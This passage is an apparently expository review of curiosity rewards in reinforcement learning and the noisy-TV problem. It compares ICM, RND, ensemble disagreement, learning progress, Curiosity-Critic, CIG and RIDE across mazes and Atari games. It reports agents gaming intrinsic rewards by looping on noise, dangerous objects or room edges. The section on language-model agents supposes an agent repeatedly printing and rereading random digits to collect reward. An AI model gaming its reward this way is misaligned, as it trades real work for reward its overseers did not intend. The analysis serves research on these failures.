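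RND's failure fits the earlier calculation about images that never repeat. The ensembles' failure is more surprising, because models trained on the same coin flips should all learn to predict the same average. Mavor-Parker and colleagues suggest that the estimate breaks down when the trap contains many new states. This may happen because the random picture becomes part of the input for the next prediction. The models have never seen that input, so their predictions of what follows differ even if they have all learned that the next picture is unpredictable.

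These results show that RND and ensembles can be trapped, but not that either usually is. An extra button that fills the screen with a new picture is about as strong a distraction as an agent could face.

### A trap that nobody planted

The same researchers found a stochastic trap in an ordinary Atari game, Bank Heist. The player drives a car through mazes, robbing banks and dropping dynamite. When the car leaves a maze through the side of the screen and comes back, the banks appear in new random places. In published videos of an agent trained with ICM's reward, the car keeps going in and out of the maze while dropping dynamite. The agent's model can't predict where the banks will appear or when the dynamite will explode.

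Mavor-Parker and colleagues measured the effect by counting the pixels that the car covered in an average episode. The ICM agent explored at first, then fell into the loop. When they gave the same ICM-style model a variance output and subtracted the predicted noise, the agent no longer fell into the loop. Removing the reward for unpredictability also removed the behaviour, which makes the explanation more convincing than the videos alone would.

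Most of the other baselines largely avoided the trap, but they didn't explore very well either. The pixel-predicting version of the aleatoric mapping agent found that the police don't chase a car that robs no banks, so it could drive around undisturbed. Two of its five runs explored well, two explored extremely well, and the fifth stopped exploring.

Atari games are famously deterministic, so the banks, like simulated static, may be unpredictable only to a model that sees nothing but the screen.

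### When the variance hides something learnable

The variance output has a drawback that no choice of η and λ removes. It learns how large the model's errors are, but it doesn't distinguish errors caused by randomness from errors that more training would reduce. The size of an error is often easier to learn than the correct prediction. If a complicated but regular animation takes 100,000 steps to learn and the variance output needs only 1,000 steps to learn that the error is large, the reward falls close to zero long before the model can predict the animation, and the agent may leave while staying would still help it learn.

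Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not guaranteed to cleanly separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. They also warn that variance estimates are unreliable for data unlike the training data, which is a problem because the method is meant to send the agent to unfamiliar places.

### Explaining the outcome afterwards

Jarrett and colleagues' *Curiosity in Hindsight* starts from the player who loses a bet on a die and can explain the loss once the die is visible. Their model makes its prediction from the current observation, the action and a short code *z*, which another network computes after seeing the outcome:

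$$r_t \approx \lVert f(x_t, a_t, z_{t+1}) - x_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

If *z* contains the result of the coin flip, the model can reconstruct the outcome exactly and the reward is zero. But *z* could contain the whole outcome every time, and then the reward would always be zero. Training therefore also penalises *z* for depending on the situation and the action, and any such dependence adds to the reward.

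A room with 100 levers and 100 coins shows why this works. Each lever has a fixed digit. If the code copied that digit, it would depend on which lever the agent had pulled. The penalty discourages this dependence, so the forward model has to learn each lever's digit. The coins' digits don't depend on which coin the agent flipped, so the code can include them without penalty.

The two levers look the same at first, because one pull of each gives 100 digits with no visible pattern. The agent has to repeat some of its pulls before the penalty can detect any dependence. The method can also fail if the code is too small to hold the noise, or if training enforces the independence poorly.

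Jarrett and colleagues added the correction to BYOL-Explore, a curiosity method that predicts learned features. The corrected version explored better than the original in a grid world with several kinds of randomness and in Atari games with sticky actions. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with very sparse rewards, the correction improved exploration with sticky actions and didn't reduce performance without them. Sticky actions are a fairer test than a noisy TV placed in the environment, because their randomness affects everything the agent does instead of being confined to one spot.

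### Comparing the model with its earlier self

Hou and colleagues avoid estimating noise by rewarding improvement, as Schmidhuber did in his second proposal. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring, uses a forward model and a second network called the error model. The reward is

$$r_t = g(o_t, a_t) - \log \text{MSE}_t$$

where MSE is the forward model's mean squared error on the new observation and *g* is the error model's estimate of the log error that the previous version of the forward model would have made there.

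At each step, the agent acts, measures the log error and stores it in a queue of about 100 entries. The agent gets no curiosity reward until the queue is full. After a fixed number of steps, the forward model trains on the stored observations and the error model trains on the queue, which contains only errors the forward model made before that update.

The method scores the forward model on each observation before training on it, which avoids the single-sample flaw that makes simpler progress measures reward noise. For the fair coin, the old and new log errors are the same on average, so the reward is zero. Another advantage of the error model over a copy of the old forward model is that it averages over many outcomes, whereas a single old error can be unusually large or small by luck.

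Hou and colleagues prove that their reward is at least as large as the information gain divided by a constant. They call it a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but the bound doesn't establish that, because a reward could satisfy it and still be larger for the less informative of two observations. Their theorem also applies to a model scored on the data it was fitted to, whereas the algorithm scores the model on new data. The proof therefore only loosely supports the method as they run it.

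The logarithm also means that a negligible improvement can earn as much reward as an important one. Reducing an error from 0.25 to 0.0025 earns about 4.6, and so does reducing it from 0.0025 to 0.000025. If a model keeps shrinking a tiny error by a constant factor, the agent keeps earning reward for perfecting what it already knows, though in practice the error eventually stops shrinking.

### Results for learning progress

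On the handwritten-digit test, the rewards for the predictable and random pairs both reached zero after about 150 training steps. The aleatoric mapping agent's rewards took about 400 steps to reach zero, and until then they differed between the two kinds of pair.

In their main exploration test, Hou and colleagues ran each method ten times in a 3D maze with three rooms and 2,176 states. One version had a wall of changing static in the middle room. In another, choosing to stand idle replaced the agent's view with a random CIFAR-10 photograph. Agents using Learning Progress Monitoring visited the most states in both versions, 1,434 with the wall and 1,340 with the idle action.

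Hou and colleagues also say that Learning Progress Monitoring covered the most states in all three versions of the maze, but their figures contradict this for the version without noise. EDT, which rewards observations that are far in time from those already seen in the episode, did best there with 1,276 states. Learning Progress Monitoring covered about 1,269, judging by its average of 1,347.6 over the three versions. The noisy wall therefore appears to have increased its coverage by 13%, though nothing in the reward explains why static should help. Chance may account for much of a difference that size.

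Another experiment used a simulated car that has to climb out of a valley, and gave the agent an extra control. Whenever the agent set this control above zero, the car froze and the agent saw random numbers instead of the car's position and speed. The table shows the percentage of 100 position-and-speed cells that each method visited, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Without noise | With noise | Relative loss |
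|---|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5 | 67.0 | 12% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2 | 61.0 | 33% |
| EDT | 82.2 | 53.5 | 35% |
| EME (another distance-based bonus) | 89.2 | 32.5 | 64% |
| RND | 45.5 | 28.0 | 38% |
| Aleatoric mapping agent | 33.0 | 13.2 | 60% |
| ICM | 90.9 | 12.8 | 86% |

Learning Progress Monitoring lost the smallest share to noise, but without noise it scored well below four other methods. With noise, it led the ensemble by six points, but its standard deviation across runs was almost fifteen, so that lead could be due to chance. The large losses of ICM and the aleatoric mapping agent are less likely to be.

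The experiments used three Atari games, each with and without an idle action that showed a random photograph. The method had the highest score in four of the six conditions, and the noise changed its scores by less than 5%. In Montezuma's Revenge without added noise, it began to score within 20 million steps, while RND needed at least twice as many.

### Subtracting the error that will remain

*Curiosity-Critic* starts with the goal of rewarding each step for how much it improves the model on everything the agent has seen so far. Computing this directly would require testing the model on the agent's entire history after every step. But if future rewards count as much as present ones, most of the terms cancel. For each observation, the improvements from successive updates add up to the model's error when the agent saw it minus the error at the end of training.

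Nobody knows the final error in advance, so a small network, the critic, learns to predict it. At each step the forward model makes its prediction and then trains on the observation. The critic then trains on the error that the updated model still makes, and the reward is

$$r_t = e_{\text{before}}(s_t, a_t) - \phi(s_t, a_t)$$

where φ is the critic's estimate. If φ is always zero, this is Schmidhuber's first reward. If φ is the error just after the update, it is the single-sample version of his second.

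The test used the 30-by-30 grid that is half learnable pictures and half noise. The table gives the model's average error on the learnable half after 35,000 steps, over five runs.

| Reward | Final error |
|---|---|
| Raw prediction error | 7.114 |
| RND on the pictures | 6.842 |
| Visit counts | 5.588 |
| Single-sample improvement | 2.939 |
| None (random movement) | 2.348 |
| RND on the agent's position | 2.220 |
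| Curiosity-Critic with a lookup table | 1.912 |
| Curiosity-Critic with a neural network | 1.858 |
| Curiosity-Critic given the true noise level | 1.736 |

By step 15,000, the raw-error agent had stopped visiting the learnable half, and its model ended up no better on that half than an untrained one. Four of the curiosity rewards did worse than no curiosity. The researchers point out that random movement works unusually well in this environment because the grid has no obstacles and the agent starts beside the learnable half.

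The critic's estimate for noisy cells came within 5% of the true noise level after only 400 steps. The agent with the neural critic spent 71% of the last 5,000 steps in the learnable half, against 43% for random movement. The version with the lookup table spent only 32% of those steps there and still finished with almost as low an error, so time in the learnable half doesn't fully explain the low error.

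The critic has the same problem as the aleatoric mapping agent's variance output, because it can learn that an error is large before the model has had time to reduce it. *Curiosity-Critic* presents this fast learning as an advantage, which it is for noise. But when a pattern is learnable only slowly, the critic's estimate follows the model's current error, so the reward shrinks to roughly the progress made in one step.

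The agent also keeps receiving a small reward for noise, because the critic learns from errors measured after the model has trained on the same observation. If the coin model moves a tenth of the way towards each outcome, an error of 0.50 before the update becomes 0.45 after it. The critic settles at 0.45, so the agent receives a reward of 0.05 per flip forever. Training the critic on errors measured before the update, as Hou and colleagues do, would avoid this. The gap between the two errors was evidently small in the grid.

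The noise in this experiment is also easy for the method to handle, for a reason the researchers don't mention. *Curiosity-Critic* clips negative rewards to zero. Every noisy picture has 200 pixels that are 0 or 1 with equal probability. If the model predicts 0.5 for each pixel, its error is the same for every possible picture, so clipping doesn't distort the reward. With the coin that lands heads nine times in ten, the average reward would stay at 0.072 per flip indefinitely, even with a perfect critic.

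### Rewarding disagreement

Deepak Pathak, Dhiraj Gandhi and Abhinav Gupta proposed ensemble disagreement in 2019. The agent trains several forward models that start from different random weights, and the reward is the variance of their predictions:

$$r_t = \text{Var}_i\left[f_i(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

The models' predictions differ for a lever whose effect they haven't learned, while their predictions for a fair coin gradually converge to 0.5. The reward is based on the differences between predictions and doesn't compare them with outcomes, so the coin's randomness affects it only through training. This method requires several models instead of one.

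However, agreement between the models isn't always a sign of knowledge. They may agree because they share a structure or learn from the same targets. Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, used an ensemble that predicts future returns instead of observations, and measured a disagreement of only about 10⁻⁷. They concluded that disagreement underestimates information gain, and used visit counts for that part of their reward instead.

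Plain disagreement also rewards an agent repeatedly for the same gap in its knowledge. *CIG* addresses this for agents that plan by imagining short sequences of future steps in a learned world model. If an agent planned fifteen steps that all examined one puzzling junction, disagreement would reward it fifteen times. Information gain would give little reward after the first look, because a second look would reveal little.

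Exact information gain over a planned sequence is too expensive to compute for neural networks. *CIG* replaces the full range of possible worlds with five models. This creates a new problem, because finding out which of five models is right can yield at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, and one observation may use it all up. The researchers avoid this by keeping only one number for each pair of steps, which measures how similar the models' disagreements are at the two steps. The reward for step *t* is then

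$$r_t = \log\left(K_{tt} + \rho - \mathbf{k}^\top \tilde{K}^{-1} \mathbf{k}\right)$$

where *K*ₜₜ is the ordinary disagreement at step *t*, ρ is an estimate of the background noise, and the last term is the part of the disagreement that the earlier steps of the plan already cover.

Suppose the disagreement is 1 at each of two steps and ρ is 0.1. The reward for the first step is ln 1.1, or about 0.10. The reward for the second step is the same if it concerns something unrelated, but if its disagreement is perfectly correlated with the first step's, the reward is ln(1.1 − 1/1.1), or about −1.66. So the agent gets more reward by planning to look somewhere else.

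### Noise that the agent can refresh at will

*CIG* includes five tasks with action-triggered noise: the two grid worlds with a recoloured floor, the robot maze with recoloured walls, a grid world where the "drop" action changes the colour of an orb, and a puzzle where a robot arm changes its own appearance whenever it presses the middle button.

Each method ran five times, and the agents received no task reward. In the three noisy grid worlds, RND, ICM and three other methods almost never solved the task. Only CIG and Plan2Explore, which uses plain ensemble disagreement, continued to succeed, and CIG succeeded more often. In the robot maze, CIG kept nearly all of its coverage, while Plan2Explore lost some.

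These two methods share an ensemble, so the gap between them comes from the reward formulas. The comparison doesn't isolate the correction for repetition, because CIG also adds the noise estimate and takes a logarithm. Resistance to noise seems to come mainly from the ensemble, and CIG's formula adds efficiency. The researchers tested the correction separately by removing parts of the reward one at a time in the robot maze without noise. Removing the correction slowed exploration, and restoring the full description of the disagreement, with its 2.3-bit limit, nearly stopped it.

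CIG wasn't the best method in every environment. In one noise-free grid world, a method called APT, which rewards the agent for reaching a wide variety of states, succeeded about twice as often as CIG. In the noisy button puzzle, Plan2Explore combined with a bonus for novelty within the episode beat CIG and did better with noise than without it. The researchers say they don't know why.

The formula also assumes one level of background noise for the whole environment. With one television and otherwise predictable rooms, the noise estimate would be too high for the rooms and too low for the television, so telling them apart would depend mostly on the ensemble.

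### Prediction by a model that learns from context

Measuring learning progress normally requires training the forward model repeatedly during exploration, which is slow. Elmoznino and colleagues avoid this with a sequence model that they train beforehand and then freeze. It adapts its predictions to the history of the current episode without changing its weights. A separate policy learns which actions to take, and its reward depends only on the sequence model's predictions.

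Their summed reward for an observation is the improvement it brings to the model's later predictions:

$$r_t^{\text{sum}} = \sum_{t' > t} \left[ \log p(s_{t'} \mid \text{history}) - \log p(s_{t'} \mid \text{history without } s_t) \right]$$

They prove that, for an ideal predictor, the expected reward is the information gain plus one term and minus another. The added term is what the observation reveals about the next observation even if the agent already knows how the environment works. The subtracted term is what the observation would still reveal about the environment to someone who already had all the later observations, and it disappears as the episode gets longer. The added term remains, which is why a television that stays on one random channel can still produce reward.

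The middle term is zero if outcomes depend only on the agent's action and the fixed properties of the environment. Flipping a coin of unknown bias meets this condition, and many scientific experiments roughly do, for instance when each test uses a fresh sample. In these settings, the summed reward approaches the information gain from below as the number of later observations grows.

The unknown coin shows how closely the different rewards track information gain. On the first flip, the information gain is 0.279 bit and surprisal is 1 bit. Learning progress, which measures how much better an ideal learner would predict the same outcome after seeing it, is 0.415 bit. The summed reward is 0.223 bit if ten more flips follow and about 0.27 bit if a hundred do. Learning progress and the summed reward both fade as the agent learns the coin's bias, but surprisal doesn't. After many flips, learning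 progress is about twice the information gain.

Elmoznino and colleagues report that the summed reward performed well in controlled experiments with numerical and symbolic environments, where it produced policies that explored optimally. For environments where one state leads to another, such as a maze, they conclude that no practical reward of this kind converges to information gain. In theory, leaving a long gap between an observation and the predictions used to score it would remove the unwanted term, but the model would then have to predict across many unseen steps, which sequence models do badly.

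All of this assumes an ideal predictor. A real sequence model may predict poorly in situations unlike its training environments, and a policy whose reward depends on those predictions has an incentive to seek out such situations.

### Penalising noise

Furutanpey and Dustdar want a single agent that explores where it can learn and otherwise prefers predictable outcomes. Their target is information gain minus λ times the randomness that would remain if the agent knew how the environment worked. A fully learned noisy television would then have a negative value.

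This penalty can also discourage learning. On the first flip of the unknown coin, the information gain is 0.279 bit and the expected remaining randomness is 0.721 bit, so the target is negative if λ is greater than about 0.39. An agent with λ = 1 would therefore avoid the flip, even though flipping would help it learn whether the coin is fair. The researchers include a safeguard that reduces the penalty when the next few steps are likely to lead somewhere unexplored.

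Their two test worlds are 10-by-10 grids, one with butterflies that move at random and one with a static maze. Neither has a source of noise that the agent can switch on. The researchers count visits using only the part of the state that the agent controls, so the random part can't produce endless new states. This avoids the hard part of the noisy-TV problem, because the designer has already specified what to ignore. The experiments mainly demonstrate the theory, and the researchers leave detailed comparisons with other methods to a later study.

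### Whether the results can be compared

The results in these papers can't be combined into a ranking of the rewards, because the papers use different environments, learning algorithms, and measures, from game scores to the accuracy of the forward model. Only comparisons within a paper, where the researchers hold most other things constant, are much use for judging the rewards.

The aleatoric mapping agent is the clearest example of the problem. In its designers' tests, it was the only method that explored well despite every noisy TV, but in Hou and colleagues' valley test it lost 60% of its coverage, more than RND did. Both results can be correct, since its performance depends heavily on η and λ and each group had to choose them for its own environment. Ensemble disagreement explored well despite the TV in MiniGrid, but failed in Mario and lost a third of its coverage in the valley test.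 It also performed well in *CIG*, where the models predict a learned summary of the image instead of pixels.

Each group also found its own method best or nearly best overall. This is normal for papers that propose new methods, but a group knows its own method better and usually has more reason to tune it. *CIG*, for example, ran its baselines with their published settings, which may not have suited the new environments.

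| Test | What changes the noise | How long one random draw lasts | Runs per method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mavor-Parker and colleagues, MiniGrid | The "done" action | One observation | 5 |
| Mavor-Parker and colleagues, Mario and Space Invaders | An added action | One frame | 5 |
| Hou and colleagues, 3D maze with a noisy wall | Nothing the agent does | One step | 10 |
| Hou and colleagues, 3D maze with an idle action | Standing idle | One step | 10 |
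| *Curiosity-Critic*, grid | Moving into or within the noisy half | One visit | 5 |
| *CIG*, noisy tasks | A particular action | Apparently until the next refresh | 5 |

Almost all of the noise in these experiments disappears immediately. Only *CIG* seems to leave the random colours in place until the agent changes them, but each new colouring replaces the last, so the agent can't combine them into anything.

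The button puzzle in *CIG* is the closest experiment to a wall of lasting marks. It has nine lights in a square, each with a button. Pressing a button switches its light and the neighbouring ones, and they stay that way, so the agent can make 2⁹ = 512 patterns. But *CIG* counts reaching a new pattern as success, so the experiment can't show whether lasting patterns the agent makes itself distract it from something else.

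In the noise-free puzzle, APT, which rewards variety, covered about as many patterns as CIG but pressed buttons roughly ten times as often. A reward for disagreement fades once the models can predict what each press does, but a reward for variety does not. If the lights had been a distraction in a larger task, APT might have spent far longer on them than CIG. An experiment could test this by putting a panel of buttons and lights in a maze, far from the goal, and measuring how long each agent plays with it. None of the experiments above did this.

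### Language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running commands on a computer. Language models usually choose each word at random according to learned probabilities, so their behaviour varies between attempts. This resembles exploration, but it is closer to the random movement used as a baseline in the *Curiosity-Critic* grid than to curiosity in the sense used here. Sampling alone doesn't reward the model for unpredictable results, so it gives the model no reason to return to a source of noise.

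The problem would carry over if developers trained such an agent with a curiosity reward equal to the surprisal of whatever text the computer returns. A command that prints 32 random hexadecimal digits would give a reward of 128 bits each time, and the agent could run it repeatedly. The agent would not get this reward for choosing random words itself, because it is based on how surprising an observation is given the action that led to it. If the agent types a random string into a file and reads it back, the string is already in the history, so its surprisal is low.

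The summed reward of Elmoznino and colleagues would be zero for random digits that appear once and vanish. But if the agent has the computer save the digits to a file and then displays the file twice, the first display makes the second predictable, which earns the agent 128 bits. The agent can repeat this any number of times. Because the file preserves the random digits, the agent is rewarded as if it had learned something about how the computer works. With access to encryption tools, it could also build Yudkowsky's device with a few commands.

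A frozen model that learns from context forgets an episode when its context is cleared, so information gain measured within the context starts again from zero. An agent that met the same unfamiliar program in every episode would earn the same reward for learning about it each time. This is the right behaviour when each episode has a new environment, as Elmoznino and colleagues intend for their policy, but a language-model agent may work in the same environment for months.

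These consequences follow from the formulas, but the experiments in this section don't test them. The agents mostly move through mazes and play video games, where making a lasting random object takes some effort or isn't possible, while an agent using a computer can make one with a single line of text.

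## What curious agents did in unmodified games

Unmodified video games show whether curious agents find noise or create their own novelty without an experimenter arranging it. In their large-scale study of August 2018, Burda and colleagues trained agents with prediction error as their only reward in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two simulated robots, Pong with a curious agent on each side, and the two Unity mazes. The agents never received the game score, which the researchers used only to measure performance.

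The researchers also hid the end-of-game signal from the agents, because it can reveal the objective. An agent that earned 1 point for every step it survived would play Breakout well without any curiosity. With the signal hidden, dying only returns the agent to the opening screen. The agent's model already predicts that screen well, so returning there earns little reward and the agent avoids dying.

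In Burda and colleagues' experiments, agents with inverse-dynamics features outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games, and agents with random features did so in 70%. A caption in the same paper gives 71% and 67% for most of the training period. The 75% figure means 36 of 48 games, well above the 24 or so expected by chance if curiosity were unrelated to score. But random play is a weak baseline, and in some games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agents did not beat it. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers lead players from one new thing to the next, so that seeking novelty and scoring points often coincide. This explanation fits the result, but they did not test it on environments designed differently.

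They saw no noisy-TV effect in the games, but the paper does not describe a systematic search for one. A score curve can't show whether a low-scoring curious agent is trapped or exploring something that earns no points. Mavor-Parker and colleagues later found such a trap in Bank Heist by watching what the agent's car did.

### Long rallies and a flashing scoreboard

In two-player Pong, two curious agents that shared part of a network controlled the two paddles. Every point one side won was a point the other lost, so the score was not a useful measure, and the researchers measured how long each game lasted instead. The rallies grew longer until they reached a step limit in the emulator, the program that imitates the Atari console. The emulator then began to cycle randomly through background colours and stopped responding to the agents' actions, and the policy broke down.

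The random colours are a kind of noisy TV, and the agents reached them through their own skill. Nothing suggests that the colours attracted the agents, because the rallies were already getting longer before any agent reached the limit. The rallies themselves are the more likely attraction, since each return sends the ball along a slightly different path, while a lost point restarts play from a familiar position. The researchers explain Breakout in a similar way, but they did not measure which moments in Pong produced the reward.

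Burda and colleagues have better evidence for what their curious agent did in Pong than for why it did it. When a single agent played against the game's built-in opponent, its games kept getting longer while its score stopped improving. They conclude that it was maximising bounces instead of points, and OpenAI likewise writes that the agent tried to prolong the game rather than win.

In Bowling, the curious agent played better than agents trained on the game's own points. OpenAI thinks this is because the scoreboard flashes after a strike in a way that is hard to predict. If so, the scoreboard is a noisy TV that the agent can switch on only by bowling well. Nobody tested this by hiding the scoreboard. The comparison agents also had a handicap, because researchers usually clip game rewards to at most 1, which gives an agent little reason to prefer a strike to a smaller score. Still, the example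 suggests that the noisy-TV effect may seem absent from the games partly because no one noticed attraction to noise where it did no harm.

### The loop between two rooms

Two months later, the same research group did find a trap in an ordinary game. In the RND paper, Burda and colleagues compared RND with an agent that predicted random features of the next screen from the current screen and action. The two agents differed only in what they had to predict. A third agent used the same learning algorithm without a curiosity reward. All three learned from the game score. The table gives their average scores at the end of training.

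| Game | RND | Forward error | No curiosity reward | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 400 | 2,497 | 4,753 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 33 | 105 | 69,571 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 1,712 | 0 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,371 | 3,426 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,246 | 3,387 | 12,327 |

In the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores 24 rooms, each of which fills the screen. By the end of training, the forward-error agent was moving back and forth between two of them, and it scored less than a sixth as much as the agent without curiosity.

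The sticky controller explains this, because it repeats the previous action a quarter of the time. If the character has just moved towards the edge of a room and the agent chooses to turn back, the screen may barely change, or the controller may repeat the earlier move and bring up the next room.

The forward model receives the screen and the chosen action, but it has no way to predict the controller's random draw. To keep its squared error low, it predicts a mixture of the two outcomes, three parts old room to one part new, and so it is wrong either way. If *D* is the distance between the features of the two rooms, the average error is

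$$0.25 \times 0.75 \times D^2 = 0.1875\,D^2$$

and no amount of training reduces it.

The controller is just as sticky in the middle of a room, but there the two possible outcomes differ only in where the character stands, which is a small part of the image. If the features of two neighbouring positions are a tenth as far apart as those of two rooms, the reward is a hundredth as large. The agent therefore gets the most reward from sticky actions at the edge of a room. After crossing, it is at the same edge on the other side and can repeat the process. The rooms are fixed and the agent has seen both many times, so only the effect of its next movement is random. RND gives almost no reward for this loop because both screens are familiar.

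The researchers scaled the curiosity reward, which would have helped preserve the loop by enlarging whatever errors remained once the rest of the game was predictable.

Of the explanations for unplanned behaviour in these games, this one has the most support. It follows from the formula, the comparison with RND changed only the prediction problem, and the researchers saw similar behaviour in Private Eye and Pitfall!. However, the evidence does not include a run of the forward-error agent without sticky actions. The large-scale study, which reported no such trap, describes repeating each action for a fixed four frames and does not mention sticky actions, so its agents' crossings may have been predictable. But those agents also played without the game score, so the two studies are not a controlled comparison. Jarrett and colleagues came closer to a test by trying their correction in this game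 with and without sticky actions.

A prediction-error reward can still help when actions are sticky. In Venture, with the same controller, the forward-error agent scored 1,712 and the agent without curiosity scored zero. In Pitfall!, the loop did not lower scores, since none of the agents found any points.

### Dancing with skulls

Burda and colleagues noticed that once an RND agent had collected all the game rewards it could get reliably, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects. In Montezuma's Revenge it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. They saw similar behaviour in Pitfall! and called it "dancing with skulls".

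They tentatively suggest that the cause is rarity. Dangerous situations are hard to reach and survive, so the agent has experienced them less often than safe ones. The predictor has trained on few images of a character in mid-air above a skull, so its error on them is high. This explanation doesn't involve randomness, since the reward would be just as high if the skull's motion were perfectly regular.

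The researchers plotted the RND reward through an episode in which the agent picked up a torch for the first time. Many of the peaks came when the agent narrowly escaped an enemy, passed a difficult obstacle or lost a life, so danger earned a high reward, at least in that episode. The plot does not show that the reward was high because such events are rare, and rarity does not easily explain why agents keep returning to danger. After thousands of jumps over a skull, such images are common, and the reward should have faded.

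Two details of the training may have kept the habit going. The skull and the character can be in many combinations of positions, so a long dance produces many slightly different images. The researchers also let the curiosity reward continue past the end of a game, reasoning that a player who dies attempting a tricky jump loses only the time needed to get back there. An agent trained this way loses little curiosity reward when it dies, so danger deters it less. Neither explanation has been tested. An experimenter could make the skull harmless and see whether the agent loses interest, since the agent would soon see a harmless skull as often as it sees a wall.

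### Tagging walls

In the mazes of Savinov and colleagues, the agent with an ICM reward fired its laser-like gadget at the walls until it ran out of ammunition. The researchers did not choose the actions to break ICM. Firing is part of the standard action set for these mazes, and an agent that does not need the gadget can ignore it. Savinov and Lillicrap explain that the effect of a shot is predictable in theory, but predicting it apparently takes more knowledge of physics than the agent has. A better model could therefore, in principle, remove the attraction to firing, but not the attraction to the controller's random draws in Montezuma's Revenge.

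The researchers partly tested this explanation. They removed all task reward and measured how much of the maze each agent covered, averaging 30 runs of each method. Then they removed the firing action and measured again.

| Method | Coverage with firing | Coverage without firing |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no reward of any kind | 191 | 217 |
| ICM | 72 | 87 |
| Episodic curiosity, trained beforehand | 475 | 492 |
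| Grid Oracle | 796 | 795 |

Without the gadget, the ICM agent still covered less than half as much of the maze as an agent with no reward at all, so firing was more a symptom of its poor exploration than the cause. In the videos, the agent tended to get stuck near walls with varied textures. The researchers hypothesize that a small movement changes the view most when the agent is close to a wall, which makes the next image hardest to predict. If they are right, the agent was producing hard-to-predict images by moving its viewpoint, and designers could not prevent this without also preventing movement.

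The ICM agent's coverage also rose early in training and then fell. Because of this, Savinov and colleagues worry that in a real task the agent may pass its peak before it finds the first task reward.

### A discount for going back

Raileanu and Rocktäschel (2020), in *RIDE*, expected agents to move back and forth for reward and built in a defence. Their method learns features in the same way as ICM but ignores prediction error. It rewards an action for how much it changes the features, divided by the square root of the number of times the agent has visited the resulting state in the current episode:

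$$r_t = \frac{\lVert \phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t) \rVert}{\sqrt{N_{\text{ep}}(s_{t+1})}}$$

An agent rewarded only for changing its surroundings can keep collecting reward by opening and closing a door, without any randomness or novelty. The reward never falls, however well the agent can predict the door. RIDE removes most of this gain by dividing the reward by the square root of the number of visits to a state, so the hundredth visit earns only a tenth as much as the first. When Raileanu and Rocktäschel ran the method without the division, the agent went back and forth between two states. RIDE's discount is one of the few remedies here whose removal brought back the predicted behaviour.

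RIDE's discount for repeat visits works only if the agent returns to states it has already visited. A floor that takes new random colours on command, or a wall on which the agent can make a million patterns, supplies a new state each time, so the count stays at 1. The researchers expect their features to leave out anything the agent cannot influence, but the agent influences both the floor and the wall. They also see it as an advantage that the RIDE reward does not fade during training, since they designed it for worlds that differ in every episode. The reward from any loop that avoids the discount will therefore not fade either.

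Raileanu and Rocktäschel also never use the reward to train the feature network. If they did, the agent could raise its reward without doing anything new in the environment, by learning features that place every pair of states far apart.

### What the bonuses cost across Atari

An agent can fall into a loop and still play well, so scores across many games are a better measure of how much these effects matter. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, added several curiosity rewards to the same learning algorithm, Rainbow, and tested them on 60 Atari games with sticky actions. Their baseline was ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value and occasionally a random one. They tuned the weight of each curiosity reward on Montezuma's Revenge, as researchers usually do.

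The curiosity rewards helped a great deal in Montezuma's Revenge but little elsewhere, where scores rose in some games and fell by about as much in others. The methods that did best on Montezuma's Revenge often did worse than ε-greedy on easy games. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), an earlier comparison, also found that the bonuses were no better than ε-greedy on five of six other hard games and typically hurt on easier ones. The table shows scores after 200 million frames in games relevant to the behaviour above, and in two where a bonus did badly.

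| Game | ε-greedy | ICM | RND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 780 | 2,796 | 5,199 |
| Private Eye | 26,039 | 26,364 | 19,422 |
| Bank Heist | 1,041 | 1,137 | 1,132 |
| Pong | 20.3 | 19.9 | 20.1 |
| Enduro | 2,153 | 32 | 2,176 |
| Chopper Command | 12,578 | 11,595 | 2,675 |

In several games where curious agents had shown strange habits, adding ICM to the game score did not visibly lower performance. The Pong agents won nearly every point instead of prolonging rallies. In Bank Heist, where an ICM agent trained without the game score drove in and out of the maze, the combination slightly beat the baseline. Adding ICM also caused no visible loss in Private Eye, one of the games with the room-switching habit, though scores there swing widely during training.

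The weight on curiosity probably explains much of this. The best weight tested for ICM was 0.005. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying forever in a loop that earns a curiosity reward of 1 per step is then worth 0.005 × 100 = 0.5. A game reward of 1 is worth more than that if the agent can reach it within about 69 steps. The loop is therefore rarely worth more in games with frequent points, but it can be in games where the next point is far away, which are the games for which researchers want curiosity.

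Enduro, a driving game, is the exception that most resembles a trap. The ICM agent scored 1,727 after 10 million frames, close to the other agents' scores. Its score was 1,683 after 50 million frames, 238 after 100 million and 32 after 200 million. The learning curves in the paper average five runs. If these scores do too, all five runs must have collapsed, because a single run at the normal level would have kept the average above 400. Someone would have to watch the agents to find out what they were doing instead. RND's failure in Chopper Command looks different, because its score there was low from the start.

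A curiosity reward can also fail to guide the agent because nearly every state earns about the same bonus. This happened in Q\*bert in *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015), where a prediction-error bonus lowered the score. The game changed so dramatically at one point that the predictor could not adapt quickly. In a submarine game from the same tests, poor prediction of the effects of surfacing helped, because surfacing earned a high bonus and the agent learned to do it at the right time. In Ali Taïga and colleagues' later comparison, ICM and RND both scored slightly above the baseline in Q\*bert, so the problem was probably the 2015 predictor rather than the game.

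Ali Taïga and colleagues also trained agents for a billion frames. On the hard games, the extra experience helped almost none of them, and only RND on Montezuma's Revenge clearly improved. They suggest that a bonus may collapse once the agent can make no further progress. Losing the bonus too early may be as serious a problem in practice as having one that never fades.

### Building games and systems in use

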